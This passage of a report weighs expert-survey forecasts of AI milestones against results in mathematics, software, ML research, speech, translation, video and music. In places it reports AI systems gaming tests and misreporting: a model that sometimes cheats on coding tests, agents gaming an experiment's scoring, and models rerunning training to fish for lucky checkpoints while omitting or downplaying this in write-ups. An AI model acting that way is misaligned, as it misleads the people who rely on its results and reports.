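The surveys recorded forecast dates but not the reasons for them, so any explanation has to come from other evidence. A few extreme skeptics did not cause the late aggregate date for theorems, since the 2016 median was even later.

A better explanation is that respondents thought research mathematics needed nearly everything that human intelligence can do. Their forecasts fit this well. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast was 43.4 years for publishable theorems and 45 for HLMI. In 2023, with mostly different people, the figures were 22 and 24, and respondents put a Millennium Prize problem later than HLMI. Both times, they expected publishable theorems only about two years before machines that could do every task better than people. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that computer scientists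 held the same view twenty years earlier, when even skeptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would mean it was time to panic.

Respondents may also have judged tasks by how hard they are for people. In 2016 they gave 5.6 years for folding laundry, which almost anyone can learn, and 33.8 for the Putnam, which is too hard for most mathematics students. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel at least 12 years before it proved publishable theorems. Alexander similarly suggests that forecasters give whatever number of years sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem. The forecasts fit both ideas, but nobody has tested either on these tasks.

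It might seem that machine learning researchers simply knew too little about mathematics. If so, mathematicians and skilled forecasters should have done much better, but many of them were surprised as well:

- In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. It took less than a year.
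- In August 2026, the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from Claude's approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. That may have been right about those methods, but a proof arrived three months later.
- Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams.
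- Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (2024) came closer. Their median date for an AI system independently solving a Millennium problem was December 2035, and they gave about a one in four chance that it would happen before 2030. Only 17 people took part, and the question also required the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Even so, their date was 15 years earlier than the 2023 survey's, so general ignorance about the future of AI does not fully explain the survey's dates.

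### Why mathematics came early

A program such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so a model can practice without a human teacher. The model attempts a proof, the program accepts or rejects it, and training makes the steps that led to accepted proofs more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times at little cost. No comparable check exists for a novel, because the only real test is whether people want to read it.

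Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on millions of problems in Lean, and it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 Olympiad, which is direct evidence that the method works. It is less clear how much formal checkers contributed to later progress. The gold-level models of 2025 wrote their proofs in English, and Aaronson notes that only some of the October results came with Lean certificates. Developers can also reward a model for correct final answers or have a second model grade its proofs, so the general advantage may be that mathematics is easy to check, with or without Lean.

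Easy checking also helps after training, because a system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a chance of 1 in 200 of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

Without a reliable check, the one good proof would be lost among hundreds of bad ones that look convincing. Claude's August run searched this way, with 650 failed ideas and 60 copies to check them, but it did not solve its original problem. Real attempts are also not independent, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. So there is good evidence that labs use this method, but much less evidence about how much of their results it explains.

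Breadth may be another advantage, since language models are trained on far more mathematics than any person can read, and some proofs may need ideas from fields that few people know together. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted by Kakaes, said that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That fits the explanation, but it is only one remark about one proof, and the proof had expert guidance. However, Moshkovitz described the construction in the Unique Games proof as completely new and bizarre, which is hard to explain by breadth alone.

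Some of the surprise may also come from overestimating the gap between contests and research. The survey stresses that Putnam questions "have known solutions". Respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems almost ten years after the Putnam milestone in the 2016 survey, and at least 12 years after it in the 2023 survey. OpenAI's October release came only ten months after AxiomProver's Putnam result. People usually need years of graduate study to move from contest problems to research, and respondents may have assumed that AI would too.

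## Building software and doing machine learning research

The 2023 survey added five milestones from the daily work of software engineers and machine learning researchers. Respondents expected AI to reach two of them within five years and two others only after 2033.

| Task | 2023 aggregate | Strongest first candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a payment-processing website | 2025–2028 | Coding agents, early 2026 | Disputed; up to 3 years early if it counts |
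| Fine-tuning an open language model | 2025–2028 | Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Reached, up to 3 years early |
| Finding and patching a security flaw | 2028–2033 | AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Reached, 3–8 years early |
| Replicating a machine learning paper | 2033–2045 | Opus 4.5, December 2025 | Disputed; over 7 years early if it counts |
| Running a study and writing a conference paper | 2033–2045 | Zochi, 2025 | Disputed; over 8 years early if it counts |

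As before, the ranges in the 2023 column come from the order of the tasks in the chart by Grace and colleagues, except for the 2028 limit for the website and fine-tuning tasks, which they state. Patching a security flaw was the last of the 33 tasks that respondents expected within ten years, so its date is probably closer to 2033 than to 2028. They expected AI to replicate a paper and write one after that, but before it produced publishable theorems in 2045. None of the five tasks has a 2016 forecast, so the leads here are measured against the 2023 aggregate.

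All five tasks rule out human help once the system has started, usually with the words "without more input from humans". A person can describe the task at the beginning, in most cases in one sentence, but nobody may then fix a bug, point out a mistake or pick the best of several results. This makes the tasks harder than they sound from their short names, because people who program with AI often correct it as they go.

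### A payment website

For this milestone, a system gets "a set of specifications" and builds a site with a frontend, a backend and "secure payment integration". "Integration" suggests that the site may pass card details to an existing payment company, as many online shops do.

By 2025, companies were selling tools that build such sites from a description, but users normally try out the result and ask for changes. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent built a whole site alone and an expert then checked its security, so the evidence is indirect.

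The best evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that AI can complete half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for the best model of 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in about three years, or a doubling roughly every five months. A simple payment site might take an experienced developer a day or two, so by early 2026 an agent had a reasonable chance of finishing one alone.

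Agents can also get finished software to the public. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) mentions that CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, shipped an agent-built app to the App Store.

Security is the main reason for doubt. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line work. The article also reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats. On a payment site, cheating could mean a checkout page that passes every test without charging anyone's card. With no human input allowed, nobody would catch this before the site went live.

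The milestone is disputed only because no public test covers every condition. A leading lab with a year to prepare could very likely do it. If the milestone was reached in early 2026, it came between zero and almost three years ahead of the forecast, depending on where in the range the forecast falls.

### Fine-tuning an open model

The system must download an open model and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The resulting model must score higher on "some predetermined benchmark metric".

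A benchmark called PostTrainBench tests almost exactly this. An agent gets a small open model and a fixed amount of time to improve the model's results on a set of tests. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, reports that scores rose from 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months. *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of research benchmarks, puts the best agents at 25 to 28%, still well below the 51% for human-tuned versions of the models. But the milestone requires only an improvement on one benchmark, so an agent can meet it while doing half as well as human developers.

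In one experiment, agents did better than people. Anthropic ran nine agents in parallel on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model has to teach a larger one. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

(score of the strong model after weak teaching − score of the weak model) / (score of the strong model after ideal teaching − score of the weak model)

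*AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* reports that AI agents recovered 97% of the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model would reach with ideal teaching, while the best human-tuned method recovered 23%. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, the agents would bring the strong model to 79.4% and the human-tuned method would bring it to 64.6%. The models came from the open Qwen family. Researchers gave each agent a vague direction and let it choose its own experiments. They also allowed unlimited scoring attempts, which made it easier to game the measure, and some agents found ways to do so.

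The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. Luna is not an open model, so this does not fit the milestone's wording, but preparing a commercial model is harder than raising one benchmark score.

Agents had therefore reached this milestone by early 2026 at the latest. As with the website, the lead could be anything up to about three years.

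### Finding and patching a security flaw

The system must find and patch a security flaw in open-source software with more than 100,000 users. It can choose the flaw, so one success is enough.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for this kind of system. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on widely used open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together, they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them.

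The real flaws matter most, because flaws planted by an organizer may be easier to find. The teams had spent up to two years building their systems, which combined language models with ordinary testing tools. The systems still qualify, because the survey asks what a lab could build and does not require a general-purpose model.

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is evidence that such patches are good enough to use. The company reported in October 2025 that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. People reviewed each fix before submitting it, so CodeMender alone would not meet the condition about human input.

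August 2025 is a fairly safe date for this milestone. That is at least about three years earlier than the 2023 aggregate forecast, and possibly as many as eight.

### Replicating a paper

To reach this milestone, an AI system must replicate a given study from a leading machine learning conference to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge. In that challenge, volunteers check whether a paper's main claims hold up. They may use the original code, but besides running it, they must judge whether it does what the paper describes.

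AI agents can already reproduce the results of published studies from the original code and data. CORE-Bench tests this by having them install the right software, run the experiments and read off the answers. *AI R&D Automation* gives scores of 21.5% for GPT-4o in September 2024 and 95.5% for Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

Rebuilding a study without the authors' code is much harder. In April 2025, OpenAI published PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents attempt this for 20 papers from the ICML conference. The best agent earned 21% of the available credit. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs earned 41% after 48 hours of work. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

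More recent tests by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), give some reason for caution. They involved SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. In one test, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 the full text of the SDPO paper, but the model still could not match the paper's score. A newer model, Fable 5.1, seemed to know the paper from its training, but gave up on implementing the technique after several failed experiments. However, the models' task was to invent a method of their own, so they may not have tried as hard to copy SDPO as someone replicating the paper would.

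Whether AI has reached the replication milestone is disputed, because CORE-Bench tests too little of the task and nobody seems to have judged an agent's report by the challenge's own standard. If the CORE-Bench result counts, AI reached the milestone more than seven years ahead of the forecast.

### AI papers in peer review

In the last task, the system is given "a one sentence description of a research question in machine learning" and has to run a study that helps answer it, then write a paper good enough for a leading conference to accept. This demands far less than replacing AI researchers altogether, which respondents expected only after HLMI.

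Two AI systems have already had papers through peer review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, summarize both cases:

- AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, wrote three papers that went to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference.
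- Zochi, from the company Intology, wrote a paper that the main conference of ACL 2025 accepted. ACL is a leading venue for language research. People helped to prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in answering the reviewers.

Acceptance is a weak test of quality, partly because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

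Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Suppose that reviewers would reject a typical AI paper nine times out of ten. With ten such papers, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

if the decisions are independent. One accepted paper therefore shows that a system can produce something acceptable now and then, after enough attempts. The milestone is stricter, because somebody asks a question and the system has to return a good paper on that question. A person who reads through a pile of drafts and submits the best one has also supplied a kind of human input.

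### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that removes most of this selection. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions and gave each to an agent. The submissions were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

One question was how the personas that language models take on are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

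The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The team intervened only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

Both papers clearly failed, with the personas paper scoring 2 and the data paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One grader, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent, after trying a few signals without success, had concluded that no useful signal existed.

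Kirgis and colleagues found in the logs that the personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, whose criticisms often matched those of the human graders. The agents needed to change their studies in response, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

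The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and each had already answered the same question in their own way. They were also co-authors of the evaluation. Two of the project's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. The agents' own AI reviewer also never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but it may reject everything, since the team had no good paper to test it on.

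The small sample is a bigger limitation, because two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. However, a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software went wrong in much the same ways. Failure had not seemed certain before the runs, when the median estimate among twelve of the project's collaborators was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for a weak acceptance.

### Rediscovering a training method

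The main part of Epoch's experiment used a more objective measure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Neither had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch then compared each model's improvement with the improvement SDPO's human inventors had achieved.

Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain when both methods had equal time. Owen and Bye note that a generous reading would give Sol 35%, without accounting for the slower training its method caused. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Owen and Bye conclude that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

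Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. This is as serious as the low scores for a task that allows no human input, because a conference paper with such results would be misleading even if reviewers accepted it.

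The experiment is harder than the milestone in one respect, because SDPO is a single successful method and leading conferences accept many papers that contribute less than a new training technique. An agent that failed Epoch's test could still write an acceptable paper explaining, for example, why an existing method fails.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search in which language models proposed ideas and a system ran them automatically. The search raised the result of one kind of model training from 48.0% to 69.4%, and cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. However, useful ideas tended to run out early.

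Prime Intellect tested newer models on a similar challenge in August 2026. The models had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline they started from took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined ingredients similar to those in earlier research.

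This fits the pattern in mathematics, where a reliable check lets a system try many things and keep what works. A one-sentence research question has no such check. The agent has to decide what would count as an answer, whether its data are good enough and when to abandon an idea, and these are the decisions that agents got wrong in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

AI can still speed up research a great deal when people make those decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR report estimating that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. This speedup does not count toward the milestone because human researchers still direct the work.

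Whether AI has reached the conference-paper milestone is therefore disputed, and the evidence leans against it. Zochi's paper is a serious candidate, and if it counted, AI would have reached the milestone more than eight years ahead of the forecast. But nobody has shown a system that can dependably write a paper worth accepting on a question chosen by someone else. The milestone could still come years early, because the forecast date was late 2033 at the earliest and developers have released stronger models since the one that Kirgis and colleagues mainly used.

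## Speech, translation, images, music and fiction

Twelve of the 2016 milestones are about speech, translation, pictures, music or fiction. Respondents expected AI to reach all but two of them by early 2028, so most of the dates have passed or are close. Many of these milestones are hard to grade because success depends on how people react to the result.

| Task | 2016 aggregate (median) | 2022 median | 2023 aggregate | Strongest candidate | Verdict |
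|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 2024 (2026) | 2027 | by 2028 | Whisper, September 2022 | Reached, up to 1.5 years early |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | 2025 (2026) | 2027 | by 2028 | NaturalSpeech, May 2022 | Disputed; 3 years early if it counts |
| Translating as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 (2023) | 2027 | by 2028 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Reached, up to 1.2 years early |
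| Telephone banking | 2024 (2022) | 2027 | by 2028 | Banks' voice agents, 2025 | Disputed; about on time at best |
| Translating a new language from one bilingual text | 2033 (2036) | 2032 | by 2033 | Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | Not reached, not yet due |
| Translating speech after learning from subtitled films | 2026 (2026) | 2028 | by 2028 | None | Not reached, too soon to call late |
| Grouping objects from unseen classes | – (2020–21) | 2025 | by 2028 | Image models, 2021 | Reached, about on time |
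| Recognizing an object seen once | 2025 (2024) | 2027 | by 2033 | PerSAM, May 2023 | Disputed; 2.5 years early if it counts |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 (2026) | 2027 | by 2033 | CAT4D, November 2024 | Reached, at least 3 years early |
| Top 40 song | 2027 (2026) | 2029 | by 2033 | "Rubberz", June 2026 | Disputed; 1.4 years early if it counts |
| New song in a named artist's style | 2027 (2026) | 2027 | by 2028 | Song generators, 2025 | Disputed; over a year early if they count |
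| Bestselling fiction | 2049 (2046) | 2032 | by 2033 | Fine-tuned ChatGPT, 2025 | Not reached, not yet due |

The medians are again Alexander's, and the limits in the 2023 column come from the order of tasks in Grace and colleagues' chart. Leads are relative to the 2016 aggregate, except the lead for grouping unseen classes, which is relative to the median.

In 2023, Alexander judged that AI had achieved only three of the twelve milestones: grouping, transcription and new-angle video. However, his table scoring the 2022 survey marks transcription and video as not yet achieved. The median forecast dates for ten of the twelve milestones were later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey. Only the dates for bestselling fiction and translation from a single bilingual text were earlier.

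### Speech

The first milestone is to transcribe speech with a variety of accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person can. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web.

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared Whisper with native speakers of British English. The people and programs had to recognize the same sentences in artificial noise, in pub noise, and from speakers wearing face masks. The large version of Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it did about as well. The smaller version and a rival model from Meta did worse than the listeners.

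The large version of Whisper tested dates from November 2023, four months before the aggregate forecast of March 2024, which counts as on time. If the original Whisper was already good enough, the milestone came a year and a half early. The evidence on accents is weaker than the evidence on noise. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. The systems got 19% of words wrong for the white speakers and 35% for the Black speakers. Whisper was trained on far more varied speech, but a strict grader would want the same comparison with people across many accents.

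The milestone for reading aloud is harder to meet, because an expert listener must be unable to distinguish the recording from a voice actor. In May 2022, three years ahead of the aggregate forecast, Microsoft researchers reported that raters comparing single sentences had no significant preference between the company's NaturalSpeech system and recordings of a person. But this test was easier than the milestone, which requires a whole passage, because the raters were not experts and the human voice belonged to a volunteer audiobook reader instead of a voice actor.

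Later evidence is closer to the milestone but still doesn't settle it. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played people 80 voices, half of them human. Listeners judged 58% of the AI copies of particular people to be human, almost as many as the 62% of real voices, compared with 41% of the AI voices that weren't based on anyone in particular. However, these were ordinary listeners, and a sound engineer might hear things they missed.

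### Translation

To meet the ordinary translation milestone, a system only has to translate as well as a bilingual person with no training as a translator, but it must do so for most popular languages and most kinds of writing.

Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, had experts mark errors in translations of news, technical and biomedical texts between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators and more than experienced ones. A junior professional should translate better than an untrained bilingual, so GPT-4 probably reached the milestone when it came out in March 2023, a little over a year before the aggregate date of June 2024.

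GPT-4 was weaker in the language pairs with less training data, and three pairs are too few to represent most popular languages. The Conference on Machine Translation's 2024 contest covered eleven pairs, including some with Czech, which the survey lists as a difficult case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, ranked first among the systems in nine of them. If the milestone is dated to that model, the forecast was almost exactly right. Either way, Alexander's 2023 verdict that AI had missed this milestone looks too harsh.

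The two tasks about new languages limit what the system may learn from. In one, it gets a single document, like the Rosetta Stone, in both English and a newly discovered language, and must then translate another text as well as a team of experts.

The closest demonstration involved Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. Its translations into Kalamang scored close to those of a person who had studied the same materials, but its translations into English, which the milestone requires, were further behind. Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that in tests like this nearly all of the benefit comes from the translated sentences rather than the grammar explanations. This is encouraging because the milestone task supplies only a bilingual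 text. However, the milestone requires matching a team of experts rather than one learner, and its aggregate date is not until January 2033.

In the other task, the system learns a new language from unlimited subtitled films and then translates speech. Products that translate speech in dozens of languages are common, but their developers had other training data for those languages and no reason to do without it. A lab could probably build a system that learns a language only from such films. The aggregate forecast was June 2026, so it is too early to call the task late even if nobody has built one.

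### Telephone banking

The telephone banking milestone requires a system to do as well as human operators, including on one-off requests, "without annoying customers more than humans". Banks began using AI voice agents on their phone lines in earnest around 2025, about a year after the aggregate forecast date of August 2024.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's experience shows why deployment is poor evidence of success. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank admitted it had been wrong and reversed the cuts.

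Whether AI meets this milestone depends on callers' attitudes as well as the agent's skill. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research company Gartner, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. A caller who dislikes talking to a machine may be annoyed even if it solves the problem perfectly, and that annoyance counts against the machine under the AI Impacts survey's wording.

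People don't always object, though. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a telephone interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever they preferred. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Recruiters, who made every hiring decision, offered jobs to 12% more of the applicants whom the AI had interviewed. However, calls to a bank are less predictable than interviews, which follow a plan, and the callers are often upset. A similar experiment with bank customers would settle the question, but until there is one, the milestone is disputed. If the voice agents of 2025 fell short, the milestone is more than two years late.

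### Pictures and video

This milestone requires a system to train on one set of object classes and then correctly group images from completely different classes. Alexander dates it to 2021, within a year of the median forecast in the 2016 survey. The definition includes no error rate or comparison with people, so the exact date depends on how many mistakes the grader allows. The median respondent in 2022 still put it three years in the future.

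The survey's example of one-shot recognition is a system that sees one picture of a platypus and can then recognize platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person. PerSAM, a research system from May 2023, takes one image with an object marked and finds the same object in other images. But its underlying image models had trained on enormous collections of photographs that certainly included platypuses, and it is hard to say that any common object was new to them. A fair test needs objects that appear in no photograph on the web, in scenes that people also find difficult. If neither PerSAM nor any later system counts, this milestone is about a year late.

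The video milestone requires a system to turn a short video of a scene into a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle, such as a walk through the same house along another path. By 2021, researchers could build such models from dozens of photographs of a motionless scene, and Alexander's date probably reflects that work. The results were realistic near the original camera positions but not further away. Google DeepMind's CAT4D, from November 2024, needs only one ordinary video. It generates the missing views, builds a moving 3D model from them and renders the scene from new positions.

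CAT4D generates whatever the camera never saw, so the back of a sofa may have the wrong pattern. The milestone requires the video to be realistic but not necessarily accurate. CAT4D came out in November 2024, three years before the aggregate forecast of January 2028, and counting the earlier systems would make the lead six or seven years.

### The trouble with "good enough to"

Two of the creative milestones refer to public success. The song must be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the piece of fiction must be "good enough to make it" onto the *New York Times* bestseller list. Neither milestone explicitly requires the work to reach the list. A grader therefore has to judge how good the work is, which a place on either list only partly measures.

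An experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) shows how loosely a song's popularity is tied to its quality. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the titles. The rest were split into eight separate groups and also saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. Early downloads attracted later ones, and the groups ended up with different hits. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but it came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere.

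An AI song that stays off the charts may therefore be just as good as one that gets on. On real charts, a famous performer, a marketing budget or a dance craze can also lift an ordinary song, and listeners may avoid a song they know was made by AI. Chart rules can also keep out a popular song. In January 2026, Sweden's official chart excluded a song made largely with AI, although it had topped Spotify's list for the country.

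A single AI hit could be luck, because so many AI songs are released. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of new releases are AI-generated or AI-assisted. If these tracks were as likely to succeed as other new music, they would hold about 40 of every 100 chart places that go to new songs. Known AI tracks hold far fewer. Typical AI songs may be worse, or it may only be that most of them come from people without a record label or an audience.

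Undisclosed use also makes the count unreliable. According to Kielty, submitters labeled about a third of those tracks as human-made. That is roughly one in eight new releases, so an AI song could already have been a hit without anyone outside the studio knowing.

### The Top 40 song

"Walk My Walk", by an invented country singer called Breaking Rust, was the first AI song to top any *Billboard* chart. It reached number one in the week of November 8, 2025, and had over 3.6 million streams on Spotify, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart* reports that it stayed at number one for three weeks and that a song by another AI singer, Cain Walker, was also near the top.

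This shows less than it seems to. As heise online's *Walk My Walk* explains, the chart ranks country songs by digital sales. Few people still pay for downloads, so a few thousand buyers can be enough to top it. "The US Top 40" most naturally means the first forty places of the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streams, radio play and sales across all kinds of music. Other AI acts had appeared on smaller charts by then, including the singer Xania Monet, who reached number 3 on a gospel chart, according to Mixmag Asia. Billboard told ABC News that it knew "Walk My Walk" was AI-generated.

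"Rubberz" is a much better candidate. The Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released this synth-pop song in early June 2026 and denied that AI had made it, as Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports. By August 4 it had climbed to number 58 on the Hot 100. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) calls it the first AI-generated song on that chart.

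The evidence that AI made the song is strong. The producer Medasin showed that Treblo, a song generator, easily reproduced the vocal style and some of the lyrical ideas. Treblo's detection tool rated the track "Very likely Treblo", and the company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. One of Treblo's founders also said that someone appeared to have used its model. Catlin (2026) reports in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With* that Fenix Flexin then admitted using AI but insisted that it had nothing to do with the recording.

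The remaining doubt is about human involvement, because the system "should output the complete song as an audio file". Medasin argues that Fenix Flexin took Treblo's finished song and layered his own voice underneath to make it look real. If so, the released version is not purely the system's output, but Treblo had essentially made the hit before he added anything. Fenix Flexin may also have written some of the words, since Treblo can turn a user's lyrics into a song. In either case, AI contributed much more than it does to many other records. For instance, the producers of one Charli XCX track used an AI plug-in to rearrange sounds, which would not count toward this milestone.

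On a strict reading, a system's unaltered song has to enter the top 40, so reaching number 58 is not enough. This version of the milestone can no longer be reached early. The aggregate forecast of 11.4 years points to late October 2027, so a song that entered the top 40 in mid-December 2026 would be only about ten months ahead, which is too little to count as early. The milestone would not count as late until the autumn of 2028.

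A lenient grader could argue that a song popular enough to reach number 58 is good enough to reach number 40 with a little more luck or promotion. The Salganik experiment supports this, since chance alone moved songs much further. But "Rubberz" already had both luck and promotion, because Fenix Flexin had been a member of a well-known rap group for years and the argument over AI brought the song months of publicity. Still, *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer* (Wexler, 2026) describes another AI song that became an internet obsession that June, so "Rubberz" was not a complete fluke.

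| Reading | Date | Against the 2016 aggregate (October 2027) | Against the 2016 median (mid-2026) | Against the 2022 median (2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: unaltered AI song in the Hot 100's top 40 | Not shown | On time at best | Late, by half a year so far | 2.5 years early at best |
| Lenient: "Rubberz" | June 2026 | 1.4 years early | On time | 3 years early |
| Most lenient: "Walk My Walk" | November 2025 | 2 years early | About half a year early | 3.5 years early |

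The lenient reading is closer to the survey's wording, because "good enough to reach" describes the song's quality, not its sales. But the main evidence is one record with some human input, so the milestone is disputed.

The forecast also depended on how the question was asked. Levermore points out that half of the forecasters, who got the fixed-probabilities form, gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance of success, while the others, who got the fixed-years form, gave a median chance of only 27.5% within ten years. "Rubberz" came out almost exactly ten years after the survey.

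### A new song by a named artist

To meet the related milestone, a system must produce a song that experienced listeners cannot distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift, but the song does not have to chart.

The song "Heart on My Sleeve", which spread online in April 2023 and sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, came close to meeting the milestone. The milestone requires a system that produces the song itself, but a human songwriter wrote and sang this one, and AI only changed the voice.

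Song generators could do that by 2025, and many people can't recognize the results as AI-made. In a poll that Ipsos ran that year for the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to label all three correctly. Random guessing would fail 87.5% of the time. The listeners did worse than that, which suggests that something about those particular songs misled them. A poll that used only three songs can't show much about AI music in general.

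*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo et al., 2025) tested whether listeners could pick out the AI song from pairs of one AI song and one human song. They did so 53% of the time when the songs were paired at random, barely better than chance, and 66% of the time when the two songs were similar in style. The similar pairs are the relevant ones, because a fan would compare an imitation of Taylor Swift with her actual songs. A fan also knows her voice and habits far better than these listeners knew the music they heard.

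A proper test would mix unreleased songs by an artist with AI imitations and play them to fans. Companies have strong legal reasons not to run one. The major record labels sued the two leading song generators in 2024, and such services usually refuse requests that name an artist. A lab may therefore be able to reach this milestone at any time but prefer not to demonstrate it. If the generators of 2025 were good enough, they reached it more than a year before the aggregate forecast of March 2027.

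### Bestselling fiction

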